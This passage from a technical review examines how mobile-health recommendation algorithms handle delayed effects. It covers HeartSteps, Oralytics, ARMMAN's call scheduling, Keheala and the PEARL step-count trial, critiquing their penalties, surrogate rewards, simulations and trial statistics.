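- At each decision point, the person is available for a suggestion with a fixed probability.
- Dosage rises and shrinks by that fixed rule.
- The expected reward depends on circumstances, dosage and action in the way the algorithm currently estimates.

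Earlier suggestions can therefore affect later rewards only through dosage. The designers wrote the rule for dosage themselves, so the algorithm doesn't have to learn how people move between states, but this design leaves out some real effects. For example, if suggestions make someone use the app less, the penalty doesn't account for it.

Suppose each unit of dosage lowers every later reward by 0.01, or about 1% of steps. Compared with silence, a suggestion raises the next dosage by 0.8 on average, because the team assumed a 20% chance that a sitting suggestion would go out anyway. That extra dosage shrinks by 5% per decision, and a discount factor of 0.9 reduces the weight of each later loss by a further 10%:

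charge = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.05

A suggestion is then worth sending only if it increases steps in the next half hour by at least about 5%. In the full calculation, the penalty varies with the dosage, because dosage also changes how effective later suggestions are.

Every night, the algorithm recalculates the charge:

1. It updates its estimate of how much a suggestion helps, using the participant's own data.
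2. It solves the Bellman equation for the simple model, which gives the future value after a suggestion and after silence at each dosage.
3. It averages these values with ones calculated from the first HeartSteps trial, using a fixed weight.
4. It multiplies the difference between the two future values by the discount factor and uses the result as the next day's charge.

Ordinary Thompson sampling sends a suggestion with a probability equal to the chance that its effect is above zero. This algorithm instead uses the chance that the effect is above the penalty for delayed effects, and keeps the probability of sending between 10% and 80%. Suppose the estimated effect is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10. With no penalty, the probability would be 84%, so the algorithm caps it at 80%. A penalty of 0.05 lowers it to 69%, and a penalty of 0.20 lowers it to 16%.

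The trial's protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, calls this algorithm a contextual bandit, which it would be if the penalty were zero. But because it solves a small planning problem every night, it could equally be called a very simple form of full reinforcement learning.

The team had to choose a discount factor and a weight on the participant's own data for the simulations that showed the 7% gain over ordinary Thompson sampling. The best discount factor was the same in all three splits of the data, but the best weight was 0.5 in one, 0.75 in another and 0.1 in the third, so it remains unclear from the simulations how quickly the charge should adapt to the individual.

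Early data from eight pilot participants showed that the penalty worked too slowly. One participant responded strongly to suggestions and received many. Her response began to weaken around July 10, but the algorithm did not really start sending her fewer until about July 16, about 30 decision points later. The penalty had lowered the probability of sending her a suggestion, but by less than Liao and colleagues wanted. For another participant, the estimated effect of a suggestion fell below zero, yet the probability of sending one stayed between 20% and 40%. The team thought this was probably too high for an app that people were meant to use for months, and began revising the algorithm.

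On average, the eight participants took 125 more steps in the half hour after a decision point than in their first week, when they only wore a tracker. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the algorithm caused that increase, let alone whether the penalty for delayed effects did.

### A charge fixed in advance

Trella and colleagues designed a simpler charge for Oralytics. They subtracted it from the brushing quality score, which is in seconds, to get the reward that the bandit learns from. This is a surrogate reward, because the team still judged the algorithm by brushing quality alone. The charge applies only when the app sends a message:

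charge = ξ₁ × [recent brushing > 111 and recent messages > 0.5] + ξ₂ × [recent messages > 0.8]

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise, and ξ₁ and ξ₂ are amounts in seconds. "Recent messages" is the share of the last 14 decisions (one week) at which the app sent a message. "Recent brushing" is average brushing quality over the same period. Both give more weight to recent decisions. Each decision counts 13/14 as much as the one after it, so the latest has a weight of 11% and the oldest 4%.

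Experts on the team chose the thresholds. They set a lower message threshold for good brushers because they thought these people were more likely to find a message annoying. The 111-second figure was the median brushing time in an earlier study, after the team capped times at 120 seconds.

Sharp thresholds can have odd results. Someone who gets a message every evening and none in the morning has a recent average of 52% at the morning decision and 48% at the evening one. If she brushes well, only a morning message incurs the penalty.

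The team chose ξ₁ and ξ₂ by simulation, trying values from 0 to 180 seconds for each. Simulated users who received too many messages became less responsive for a week, keeping 80%, 50% or none of their response, depending on the version of the simulation. They recovered fully if they were receiving fewer messages by the end of the week. The team ran 100 simulated trials of 72 users for every pair of values in each version.

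A bandit with no penalty did worst in all three versions, on average and for users at the 25th percentile. The best penalty improved average brushing quality over the worst by roughly 6 seconds per session when habituation was mild, and by roughly 12 seconds in the two harsher versions. At the 25th percentile, the best ξ₁ was zero. Trella and colleagues explain that people who brushed that poorly rarely crossed the 111-second threshold. They planned to set both values to 100 as a compromise and reconsider them as more data came in.

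These results support the penalty less strongly than they appear to, because the simulated users habituated under exactly the conditions that trigger it, which made its thresholds correct by construction. All three versions also included habituation. In a version without any, a bandit with no penalty should have done best, since the team assumed that a message never reduces the brushing that follows it. The simulations show that a penalty helps when the designers have guessed correctly how people habituate to messages, but the team had to guess without data from people who had received them.

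A penalty of 100 seconds is reasonable only if habituation is severe. Suppose a message normally adds 7 seconds of brushing. If an excess message wiped out that effect for the next 14 decisions, people would lose at most 98 seconds of brushing. If they kept 80% of their response, they would lose at most about 20 seconds.

The algorithm also has to learn the charge from its reward data, using a model in which the benefit of a message changes linearly with the share of recent messages and so can't jump suddenly. Suppose good brushers' recent averages are equally often 20%, 40% and 60%, and only those at 60% incur the 100-second charge. The best-fitting line gives charges of 83 seconds at 60% and 33 seconds at 40%, and a bonus of 17 seconds at 20%. The algorithm would therefore send fewer messages to people at 40%, who had not crossed the threshold, and extra messages to those at 20%. HeartSteps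 avoids this distortion because it applies its charge when it decides whether to send a message, without changing the reward data.

Trella and colleagues confirm that the deployed algorithm used a penalty of this form, though it probably applied to few decisions. In the trial data, the third quartile was 45% for recent messages and about 100 seconds for recent brushing. If the trial kept the planned thresholds, fewer than a quarter of decisions could have incurred a penalty. The algorithm may have learned to stay below the thresholds, or it may have sent few messages for other reasons. The team could investigate this by simulating the trial again without the penalty, but its published analysis tested other design choices.

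### Rewarding a prediction of the distal outcome

A charge corrects for a message's effect on later rewards, but the rewards themselves may predict the distal outcome poorly. Designers can instead reward a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement that predicts the distal one. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) gives the example of using changes in cholesterol as a surrogate for heart disease over the next year. It describes three approaches: replacing the distal outcome with the surrogate, using the surrogate to fill in missing distal outcomes, or fitting one statistical model to both.

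A prediction can be easier to learn from than the outcome itself because it leaves out noise unrelated to the surrogate. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) uses this method in a simulated version of HeartSteps, predicting the reward from the proximal outcome, app engagement, and an estimate of the previous reward. Suppose surrogates explain 20% of the variance in a weekly score. If a message affects the score only through those surrogates, and designers already know the prediction formula, detecting the message's effect from the prediction takes a fifth as much data as detecting it from the score.

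If the "only through" condition fails, the predicted reward can favor a harmful action. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (2024), which describes a redesign of HeartSteps, uses people's daily commitment to being active as the reward. It assumes that a notification affects that day's commitment only through the steps taken in the next 30 minutes. Suppose every 100 steps predict a gain of 0.1 points in commitment. A friendly suggestion adds 100 steps. A nagging one adds 200, but also makes the person resent exercise, which directly lowers her commitment by 0.3 points. The predicted gain is 0.2 points for the nagging suggestion and 0.1 for the friendly one, but the nagging suggestion actually lowers her commitment by 0.1 points.

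The relationship must also be causal. If healthier people both walk more and feel more committed, steps will predict commitment even if getting someone to walk more has no effect on their commitment. The relationship also has to stay the same over time and for every action the algorithm might choose.

The next version of HeartSteps will aim to improve people's feelings about being active instead of their 30-minute step count. The change is based on recent evidence, cited in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, that these feelings predict whether people stay active better than short bouts of walking do.

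Designers can check a surrogate by measuring the real outcome some of the time. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, propose a bandit that sees the surrogate after each action and then decides whether to spend part of a limited budget on measuring the primary outcome. It measures more often when the result would help it choose between competing policies and when the surrogate leaves the outcome uncertain. It learns from

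feedback = prediction + (outcome − prediction) / probability of measuring

when it measures, and from the prediction alone when it doesn't. Suppose the surrogate predicts 0.6, the true outcome is 0.2, and the chance of measuring is 25%. The feedback is −1.0 a quarter of the time and 0.6 otherwise, which averages 0.2. The method therefore corrects a misleading surrogate on average, at the price of more noise. In Lee and Kosorok's guarantee, measuring one outcome in 100 allows about 5.5 times as much regret as measuring them all.

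Tests of the method used synthetic data and records of people watching videos. The method doesn't account for the burden that surveys can place on people using a health app. It also needs an outcome that can be attributed to a single action. Blood pressure after three months reflects every message the person received, so measuring it wouldn't show which messages had helped.

### When opening the app stops mattering

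LowSalt4Life 2 used opening the app within 30 minutes as the bandit's reward, as a stand-in for choosing low-sodium food. The study shows how a surrogate can fit well at first and then worse as the intervention succeeds. Gonzalez and colleagues considered asking people what they chose, but expected the surveys to be burdensome, often unanswered and possibly inaccurate.

Suppose that in the first month a notification raises a shopper's chance of opening the app from 10% to 40%, and she uses the app to find low-salt products. Six months later she knows which products to buy and no longer opens the app in the store. A notification might still raise her chance of buying the low-salt version from 80% to 90%, but the bandit would record no benefit.

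The team added terms that let the effect of a notification change after two months and again after four. These terms help the model follow a decline, but they can't distinguish a person who has learned the habit from one who is tired of the notifications. The algorithm also updates each participant's probabilities only twice, at two and four months. A participant's behavior after four months can't change her own notifications, although it can inform decisions about people who joined later.

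Updates are rare partly because data arrive slowly. The team expected two to four decision points per person per week, or about 16 to 32 in the two months before the first update. During those months, the app sent a notification 80% of the time. With so few data, the logistic regression that predicts app opening can run into *separation*, where some combination of circumstances predicts the result perfectly. If a participant has visited a restaurant twice on a holiday and opened the app both times, ordinary logistic regression pushes her estimated chance of opening it toward 100% and the matching coefficient toward infinity, and the calculation may fail.

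Gonzalez and colleagues prevented this with weakly informative priors, which pull each coefficient toward zero. A simple version adds two imaginary visits, one where she opened the app and one where she didn't, so the estimate becomes 3 out of 4, or 75%. Their priors pull harder on combinations of factors than on single ones, because the data contain fewer examples of each combination. The model also uses partial pooling between participants.

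The team also limited how many combinations the model could include. In simulations where context did not change a notification's effect, this design had somewhat more regret than a simpler model. Where context mattered a lot, it did far better than the simpler model and about as well as the most complicated one, which took over 14 days per simulation.

All this keeps the model running, but it doesn't make app opening a better measure of diet. The team plans to examine after the trial whether the reward was suitable, and suggests adding a penalty for messages, like the one in Oralytics, in future work.

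### What the repairs leave out

A fixed penalty is wrong at some point in every course, because fewer later decisions remain to be affected as the course goes on. At the last decision none remain, so the correct penalty is zero. The penalty for dropout risk should also decline. In the earlier dropout example, it should be 5 seconds when the remaining messages would add 500 seconds of brushing, and 2.5 seconds when they would add only 250. Neither HeartSteps V2 nor Oralytics penalized dropout risk in this way.

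Designers have also focused on delayed harm. The Oralytics penalty can reduce the reward for a message but never increase it, and the HeartSteps dosage fades too quickly to represent a habit that takes weeks to form. In principle, a bonus for delayed benefits would be as easy to add as a penalty. In the previous section's example, a lesson lowers today's reward by 1 point but leads to later gains worth about 1.6 points at a discount factor of 0.9, so a bonus of that size would lead a bandit to offer the lesson. But designers would need to know how large the benefit is, and too large a bonus would make the bandit offer lessons too often.

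Leaving out delayed benefits can matter a great deal once the reward includes a penalty for burden. The simulation model in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* starts from estimates based on earlier HeartSteps data. In this model, a one-unit rise in the proximal outcome raises the reward by only 0.029, but 86% of any change in the reward carries over to the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total benefit is about 0.13, over four times the immediate one. A bandit that weighed only the immediate benefit against the full penalty for burden would therefore send too few messages. The 86% may be too high, because the team pooled data across users and some of the persistence may just reflect lasting differences in commitment between them.

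Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, account for both benefit and burden in their design for ADAPT, a nine-month trial that uses the HeartSteps app. In their model, a suggestion can improve how someone feels about physical activity by the end of the week, but it can also make the app seem less useful, which harms those feelings a week later. They chose an algorithm that plans ahead over a bandit with a penalty in its reward. Even so, they use data from an earlier trial to estimate how the app's perceived usefulness changes, and they keep that part of the model fixed because the signs of burden in one participant's data are too weak and sparse to learn from.

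## Systems that do plan ahead

Some systems that plan ahead have been used with real people. One in India has helped health workers decide which of several hundred thousand mothers to call, and an experiment with smokers compared planning ahead with choosing only for immediate benefit. In both cases, the designers estimated delayed effects from data they already had, whereas an app like Oralytics would have had to learn them during the trial.

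### Whom to call in India

ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit, sends pregnant women and new mothers automated health voice messages of one or two minutes. About 90% of the women live below the international poverty line, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them and sort out problems, but they can reach only a small share each week. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, the system that chooses whom to call.

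SAHELI treats the choice of whom to act on as a *restless bandit*, which plans ahead despite its name. It models each person as a small MDP and limits how many people the program can act on at once. "Bandit" refers to the choice among people, and "restless" means their states change even when nobody acts on them.

Each mother has two possible states. She is engaged if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds that week, and otherwise not engaged. The program either calls her or doesn't, and it earns a reward of 1 for each week she is engaged. Her MDP therefore needs only four probabilities: the chance that she will be engaged next week from each state, with and without a call.

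The limit on calls makes the exact problem intractable, because the best choice for one mother depends on everyone else's state. With 3,000 mothers there are 2³⁰⁰⁰ combined states. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut that handles each person separately. It supposes that the planner receives a bonus for every week it leaves a mother alone. A large enough bonus would make the planner skip the call. The *Whittle index* is the smallest bonus at which calling and not calling are equally good. Each week, health workers call the mothers with the highest indexes.

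Suppose two mothers have both stopped listening.

| | First mother | Second mother |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening next week without a call | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of listening next week with a call | 60% | 25% |
| Weekly chance of stopping again once she listens | 40% | 5% |
| Extra weeks of listening from one call | 0.43 | 2 |

If calls help only mothers who have stopped listening, and later weeks count fully, the index equals the extra weeks of listening:

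index = rise in the chance of listening / (chance of restarting without a call + chance of stopping again)

A bandit would call the first mother, because a call raises her chance of listening next week by 30 percentage points, compared with 20 for the second mother. But the first mother often starts listening again without a call, and she soon stops again. The second mother rarely restarts without help, and once she does, she keeps listening. A system that plans ahead would therefore call the second mother at any discount factor above about 0.48, which corresponds to a horizon of only about two weeks.

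### What the field trials tested

The first trial began in April 2021 with 23,003 women in three groups. Health workers chose whom to call by Whittle index in one group and by rotation in another, and they called nobody in the third. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports an average of 225 calls a week for seven weeks in each of the first two groups, enough to reach about a fifth of each group.

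The group that received no calls lost 1,944 weeks of listening, compared with what it would have had if everyone had continued as they started. Calling in rotation prevented the loss of 101 of those weeks, and calling by Whittle index prevented the loss of about 620. Each call saved about 0.4 weeks under the index and 0.06 in rotation. The evidence that the index beat making no calls (p = 0.044) was stronger than the evidence that it beat rotation (p = 0.098).

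A second trial assigned 9,000 women to three equal groups and made 300 calls a week in two of them for six weeks. Both calling groups used the Whittle index, but the designers trained the underlying models differently. They trained one to predict changes in engagement as accurately as possible and the other to produce call lists that would have worked well on past data, since a prediction error matters only if it changes who gets a call. The first approach prevented 10% of the losses seen without calls, and the second 31%.

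Both models planned ahead, so the gap between them comes from training rather than the planning horizon. The same kind of approach as the first had prevented 32% of losses in the earlier trial, although the second trial made about three times as many calls per woman. The results vary too much for either trial to give a precise estimate of what the index adds.

More importantly, neither trial included a short-sighted system, such as one that calls the women most likely to respond next week. That might also have beaten rotation, which ignores all information about the women. The trials show that a planning system can work in a large program, but not that it worked because it planned ahead.

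A later study of 34,453 women tested whether the calls changed health behavior. After the births, interviewers who didn't know which group each woman was in asked about her health. About 31% of the women the algorithm had selected in the calling group said they were still taking calcium, against 24% of similar women in the control group, who received no call. For iron the figures were 28% and 23%, a difference that Verma and colleagues call significant although its p-value was 0.098. These comparisons test whether a call helped the selected women, not how well the algorithm selected them.

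SAHELI went into regular use in April 2022 and had served over 350,000 mothers by the time the project ended in 2025. Planning was feasible because each mother's model was tiny, and the designers could estimate its four probabilities from records of earlier mothers, using facts such as age, education, income and phone ownership, instead of learning them from scratch. *Optimistic Whittle Index Policy* (2022) describes an algorithm that would learn the probabilities while making calls, but its experiments all ran in a simulation built from ARMMAN's data.

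### One step better than the existing policy

Researchers have compared a system that plans ahead with a bandit for Keheala, the Kenyan tuberculosis service mentioned earlier. Patients confirm each day that they have taken their medicine. If someone hasn't confirmed for 48 hours, a support worker may call. On an average day in the trial that supplied the data, 210 of 608 patients qualified for a call, but the staff made only about 26 calls. The order of the queue was effectively random.

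In *Policy Optimization for Personalized Interventions in Behavioral Health*, Baek, Boutilier and colleagues (2023) built a simulator from these records. It uses 34 facts about a patient, and whether she gets a call, to predict whether she will confirm the next day. Simulated patients confirmed on 54.2% of days without any calls, and on 62.0% under the existing policy with 26 calls a day.

A contextual bandit that used Thompson sampling to maximize next-day confirmations matched the existing policy with 23 calls a day, three fewer than that policy used. At the smallest budgets, it did worse than calling eligible patients at random.

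Baek and colleagues' alternative makes one round of improvement to the existing policy:

1. For each patient and day in the old records, find the share of her remaining days on which she confirmed.
2. Fit one formula that predicts this share after a call and another that predicts it after no call.
3. For each patient today, subtract the second prediction from the first and multiply by the days of treatment she has left.
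4. Call the patients with the largest results, up to the day's budget.

Suppose a patient has 100 days left, and the formulas predict that she will confirm on 60% of them with a call today and 52% without one. The call is expected to add 8 confirmed days. For a patient with 20 days left and a predicted gain of 15 percentage points, a call is expected to add 3, so the first patient has priority even though her rate improves less.

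The formulas assume that the old policy will continue after today, so the results can be estimated directly from the old records. Repeating the procedure would mean predicting the results of a policy that nobody has used, which takes far more data.

This method reached 62.2% with 12 calls a day, slightly better than the existing policy did with 26. When this method also had 26 calls a day, it reached about 65%. The next table shows whom each policy called when all three had 26 calls.

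| Average for the patients called | Existing policy | Bandit | One-step improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the chance of confirming next day | 8.8 points | 13.2 points | 10.6 points |
| Chance of confirming next day without a call | 18% | 35% | 22% |
| Days of treatment left | 68 | 92 | 109 |

The bandit found the patients with the largest immediate response, so it learned its objective correctly. But many of them would soon have restarted without a call, like the first mother in the earlier example. This is unusually direct evidence that the objective itself can be the problem.

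Baek and colleagues blame the bandit's poor results at small budgets on too little data. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own method learned only from the records used for the bandit's starting estimates, while the bandit kept collecting more. Long-run effects may have been fairly easy to learn here because a call that restarts someone's routine can help on many later days.

These results come from a simulator that may be biased toward planning. It builds a patient's future by chaining next-day predictions, which depend partly on how often she confirmed in the past week. Some people confirm often because they are conscientious. If the simulator treats that lasting difference as an effect of last week's confirmations, it will overstate how long the benefit of a call lasts. Baek and colleagues validated the next-day predictions, which can be accurate even if the simulator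 makes this mistake.

The method's guarantees are also limited. Baek and colleagues give an example in which it does worse than the policy it started from. They prove that this can't happen if the old policy chose patients independently at random and the new one has at least as large a budget. They also prove that, in a simplified two-state model, the method achieves at least about half of the best possible improvement when calls are rare.

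Planning was feasible for Keheala because the queue had been nearly random, so the old data included similar patients who had and hadn't received calls. The method didn't need a small set of states, since a regression can handle 34 facts at once. A version of the Whittle index that divided patients into 45 states gave less consistent results, and the one-step method beat it even when restricted to the same 45 states.

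### Persuading smokers

*Addressing people's current and future states in a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman, 2022) reports a direct comparison on people. A text-based virtual coach asked daily smokers to do small activities to prepare them to quit, such as ranking their reasons for stopping. The coach could cite experts, mention what other people think, appeal to the smokers' own commitment, help them make an if-then plan, or use no persuasion. At the next session, the smokers rated their effort from 0 to 10.

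For the first two sessions, the coach chose at random. The team used 516 people's responses to work out four policies, then randomly assigned each participant to one of them. The policies did not change after that.

| How the coach chose | Average effort, session 3 | Average effort, session 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best average result for everyone | 5.49 | 5.59 |
| Best immediate result in the person's state | 5.20 | 5.46 |
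| Best result counting future states | 5.32 | 5.88 |
| The same, giving more weight to data from similar people | 5.29 | 5.11 |

The second policy is the one a contextual bandit would aim for, and the third plans ahead with a discount factor of 0.85. By session 4, the planning policy was ahead by 0.42 points. With about 130 people per group and a standard deviation near 3, that is 1.2 standard errors, so the experiment doesn't establish whether planning helped.

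The experiment was also too short to show much benefit from planning. A discount factor of 0.85 means a horizon of nearly seven decisions, but the team measured effort for only two sessions after switching on the algorithms. If an early message made someone easier to persuade later, the benefit could appear in only one measured session.

The coach's choices differed when it took future states into account. The short-sighted policy used no persuasion in three of its eight states, while the planning policy did so in only one of its eight. But each policy defined its states by three yes-or-no facts about the person, and the two shared only one of these, whether she thought she could do the activity. The difference in choices therefore can't be attributed to the planning horizon alone.

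To test stability, the team repeatedly drew 2,000 of its 2,366 recorded responses and recalculated the policies. The planning policies agreed with each other at 0.54 and the short-sighted ones at 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither kind was very stable, but the planning policies were only slightly less so. With eight states and five actions, then, planning further ahead need not require much more data.

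*Persuading to Prepare for Quitting Smoking with a Virtual Coach* (Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman, 2023) used the same responses to show that a person's state helps predict both her effort and her next state. Planning requires this, but it also requires messages to differ in how they change the next state. If motivated people stay motivated whatever the coach writes, their current state will predict their next one well, but planning will not help.

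Human support may be a better candidate for planning ahead. In *Psychological, economic, and ethical factors in human feedback*, Albers, Melo and colleagues (2025) gave 679 smokers and vapers a 20% chance of receiving feedback from a person between chatbot sessions. Feedback increased their effort and made them more likely to stay in the program. Retention affects every later session, so a policy that rations feedback by immediate effort alone would undervalue that feedback. The team fitted a reinforcement learning model to the data afterwards, but it did not decide who received feedback during the study.

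### The causal-graph design for HeartSteps

HeartSteps still uses a contextual bandit, according to *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026). Gazi and colleagues drew a causal graph for the fifth HeartSteps deployment. As described earlier, such a graph can reduce how much an algorithm has to learn. Experts can also use it to decide what information a planning algorithm can safely discard.

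*Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* considers five decisions a day that jointly affect one daily reward. Without a causal graph, the state might have to include everything that has happened since the study began. In the example graph, only two daily summaries carry information from one day to the next, one of them the person's commitment to being active. During the day, the algorithm also needs the current context and the results of earlier decisions, such as the steps that followed each one. It doesn't need a record of whether it sent a suggestion, because in the graph suggestions have effects only through those results.

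If the graph is right, no other summary of the history allows a better policy. The researchers had not used their algorithm on people, but they tested it in simulations built from HeartSteps data, where it also worked well when some of the graph's assumptions were wrong.

The problem is harder in the ADAPT design. The algorithm will make up to 12 decisions a week, but the weekly questionnaire produces only one score for how a person feels about being active. Over 36 weeks, that is up to 432 decisions and at most 36 scores per person. About 75 cardiac rehabilitation patients will each have a separate algorithm, which will start from estimates based on an earlier trial.

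Liu and colleagues built a simulator from data on 28 participants in that earlier trial and simulated the new one 200 times. Planning about ten weeks ahead (a weekly discount factor of 0.9) worked better than planning two weeks ahead (a factor of 0.5). But even with the longer horizon, the standard planning algorithm did no better than sending suggestions at random half of the time. This was true whether the simulated suggestions had weak, moderate or strong effects.

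Only one version beat random sending. It divided each week's score among the 12 decisions based on what happened after each one, so a suggestion followed by a long walk could get more credit than one followed by no walk. The gain was small except where suggestions had strong effects. Some of the gain came from dividing the score, which bandits can also do, since it turns a delayed outcome into an earlier signal. The team didn't simulate a bandit, so it's unclear from the results how much planning added.

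In October 2026, the ADAPT trial was still forthcoming. Expert knowledge, an earlier trial and a simulator made it possible to design an algorithm that plans ahead, but the simulations give only modest reason to expect it to outperform random suggestions.

### Adherence that responds to treatment

A person's response to a recommendation can also change how she responds to the next one. Pulick and colleagues model this with a single number for her engagement:

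tomorrow's engagement = share of today's that persists + effect of being asked + effect of doing it + chance

Higher engagement makes a person more likely to follow a recommendation. Suppose being asked to exercise lowers tomorrow's engagement by 0.2, and actually exercising raises it by 0.3. Someone with an 80% chance of complying gains 0.04 on average, while someone with a 40% chance loses 0.08. The same request therefore makes the first person more likely to comply next time and the second less likely. On average, it raises engagement only if the chance of complying is above two thirds. A bandit might send the request to both people, because either might exercise today.

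Pulick and colleagues' algorithm learns how each patient responds during treatment and uses this to plan ahead. It makes optimistic estimates for options it is uncertain about, which leads it to explore them. Among the patients for whom the algorithms did worst, its average regret was one-third to one-half that of the next-best method.

The team generated these synthetic patients from a dynamic model fitted to data from a trial on sitting at work, which favors an algorithm that plans with a similar model. The algorithm also assumes that the app observes engagement every day with no missing data. Pulick and colleagues suggest collecting this data through daily check-ins, but people who are losing interest are the most likely to skip them. Planning was manageable here because the state was a single number, and whether an app can measure that number in real patients remains to be tested.

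### When planning ahead is worth trying

The ARMMAN and smoking systems both learned before they acted. This avoids much of the data-scarcity argument for bandits. A fixed policy is also easier to run unattended than a bandit, because nothing has to update. Its weakness is that it can't correct itself if new people differ from the old ones. Full reinforcement learning is worth preferring to a bandit under roughly these conditions:

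1. Delayed effects could change the decision. This is more likely when a program has to ration its help. In the example of the two mothers, a program with enough staff would call both, and the bandit's ranking would do no harm. With one call available, the ranking decides who gets it.

2. A few measurable facts carry most of the effect forward, as with ARMMAN's two states, or the data are rich enough for a regression to predict long-run results directly, as with Keheala.

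3. Past data show what happened when similar people did and didn't receive the same actions, preferably chosen at random. The smoking study had 516 responses for 40 combinations of state and action, or about 13 each. Oralytics had only its nine-person pilot.

4. The team can work out the policy beforehand and keep it fixed, or at least start from a good estimate and let new data adjust it slowly.

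5. A simulator based on real records lets the team compare the planner with a bandit and with random choice. It can expose a planner that isn't worth deploying, as the ADAPT simulations did for the standard algorithm. Because a simulator can exaggerate how long effects last, a planner that wins there still needs a randomized comparison with a short-sighted policy on real people.

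## What randomized trials of bandit interventions found

A trial that compares people who get messages chosen by a bandit with people who get no messages can show that a program works, but not that the learning contributed anything. Testing the learning requires a group that gets similar messages from a method that doesn't learn. Only a trial that includes both a bandit and full reinforcement learning can show which works better. Reports of success tend not to separate these questions.

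### PEARL's four groups

PEARL, the step-count trial, ran in 2024 with 13,463 unpaid participants, all American Fitbit users aged 22 to 60 who reported walking fewer than 8,000 steps a day. Lee and colleagues randomly assigned them to four groups of about 3,300 to 3,400 people for 60 days. One group got only the Fitbit app's standard notifications. The other three got one nudge a day from the same collection of about 155 messages.

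The messages covered six themes, such as planning and the benefits of exercise, and went out at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m., so the app had 12 possible actions. In the random group, all 12 were equally likely. In the survey group, the app favored themes that matched the barriers people had reported when they joined. Someone who scored 3 for trouble with planning and 1 for each of the other five barriers had a 3 in 8 chance of getting a planning message each day, and these odds never changed.

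In the bandit group, a model predicted the reward of each action from facts such as the person's age, survey answers, recent steps and nudges over the past week. The reward was

(steps in the 24 hours after the nudge − usual steps) / usual steps

where the usual figure came from the month before the trial. An extra 500 steps therefore earned 0.1 for someone who usually took 5,000 and 0.2 for someone who usually took 2,500. This gave more weight to people who walked little, although the team judged the trial in plain steps. The system chose each person's nudge overnight, and once a week it retrained the model on all the data from the bandit group.

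Lee and colleagues write that the algorithm optimizes cumulative reward over time, but this total is a sum of immediate rewards, each predicted from that day's state. Unlike full reinforcement learning, the algorithm does not attribute outcomes after the first 24 hours to that day's nudge.

It is unclear how much the algorithm explored. Lee and colleagues report an exploration setting of 0.7 or 0.8. Under their formula, the app would have sent the model's preferred action on only 27% to 36% of days, but their explanation of the setting implies 73% to 82%. If the formula is right, the same model might have achieved more with less exploration.

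### What the bandit added

The table shows how much more daily steps rose in one group than in another, measured from the month before the trial. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Difference in daily steps | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit minus no nudges | 296 (140 to 452) | 210 (46 to 374) |
| Bandit minus random nudges | 218 (64 to 372) | 147 (−15 to 309) |
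| Bandit minus survey rules | 238 (86 to 391) | 135 (−25 to 295) |
| Random nudges minus no nudges | 78 (−79 to 234) | 63 (−102 to 228) |
| Survey rules minus random nudges | −20 (−172 to 132) | 12 (−148 to 172) |

Random nudges had no clear effect, and the survey rules did no better. So if the bandit's 210 extra steps in the second month are real, most came from how it chose the messages.

The group without nudges also walked more than before, by 390 steps a day in the first month, perhaps because spring was coming or because the trial had selected people who had been unusually inactive the month before. The bandit group's increase was 676 steps, so without a comparison group the bandit would have seemed more than twice as effective as it was.

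None of the four comparisons that the trial team had listed as primary, all in the second month, showed a statistically significant difference. One compared random nudges with no nudges, and the other three compared the bandit, the survey rules and random nudges with one another. The bandit did differ significantly from no nudges. The paper's abstract reports that result under the primary analyses, but the comparison was not on the team's list. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025), a preprint on the same trial, gives a P value of .076 for the bandit against random nudges, meaning that a gap at least this large would have a 7.6% chance of occurring if the two methods worked equally well. Correcting for the four comparisons raised the P value to .195, which the final paper gives as .19.

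That P value may be too high. People who walk a lot in one month usually walk a lot in the next, so comparing each person with her own baseline should remove much of the noise. But the paper's standard errors are within one step of what its group figures would give if the baseline and follow-up had come from different people. If people's step counts in the two months had a correlation of 0.6, the standard error for the bandit against random nudges would fall from 83 steps to about 54. The 147-step advantage would then be significant even after the correction, with a P value of about .02.

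The usual formulas can understate uncertainty when an algorithm pools people's data, which may partly offset this error. A reanalysis that addressed both problems would be more informative than the published result of "not significant".

The analysis covers 7,711 people, which is 57% of those enrolled, not the 68% given in the paper. Of the rest, 1,522 withdrew and 1,511 had too little step data. Most of the others had presumably walked more than 8,000 steps a day in the baseline month. Excluding these active walkers does not bias the comparison, because the team measured their baseline before any nudges. But withdrawal and missing data came later and could depend on the group. The team analyzed 55% of the people assigned to no nudges and 59% of those assigned to the bandit, a small gap that could still bias a difference of 147 steps in either direction. The team did not fill in missing data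 in the main analysis but did in another.

Lee and colleagues registered the trial with ClinicalTrials.gov only after running it, which would normally raise the suspicion that they chose the primary comparisons after seeing the results. That is less likely here because Emir-Farinas, Seneviratne and colleagues (2024) had posted a protocol, *Evaluating PEARL*, on another public registry in the year of the trial. The primary comparisons also make the results look worse, so a team would not have chosen them in hindsight.

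People seemed to prefer the bandit's choices. In the exit survey, 37% of respondents in the bandit group rated the nudges' customization and relevance favorably, compared with 27% in the random group and 25% in the survey group. However, 11% of respondents in the group that received no nudges also gave a favorable rating.

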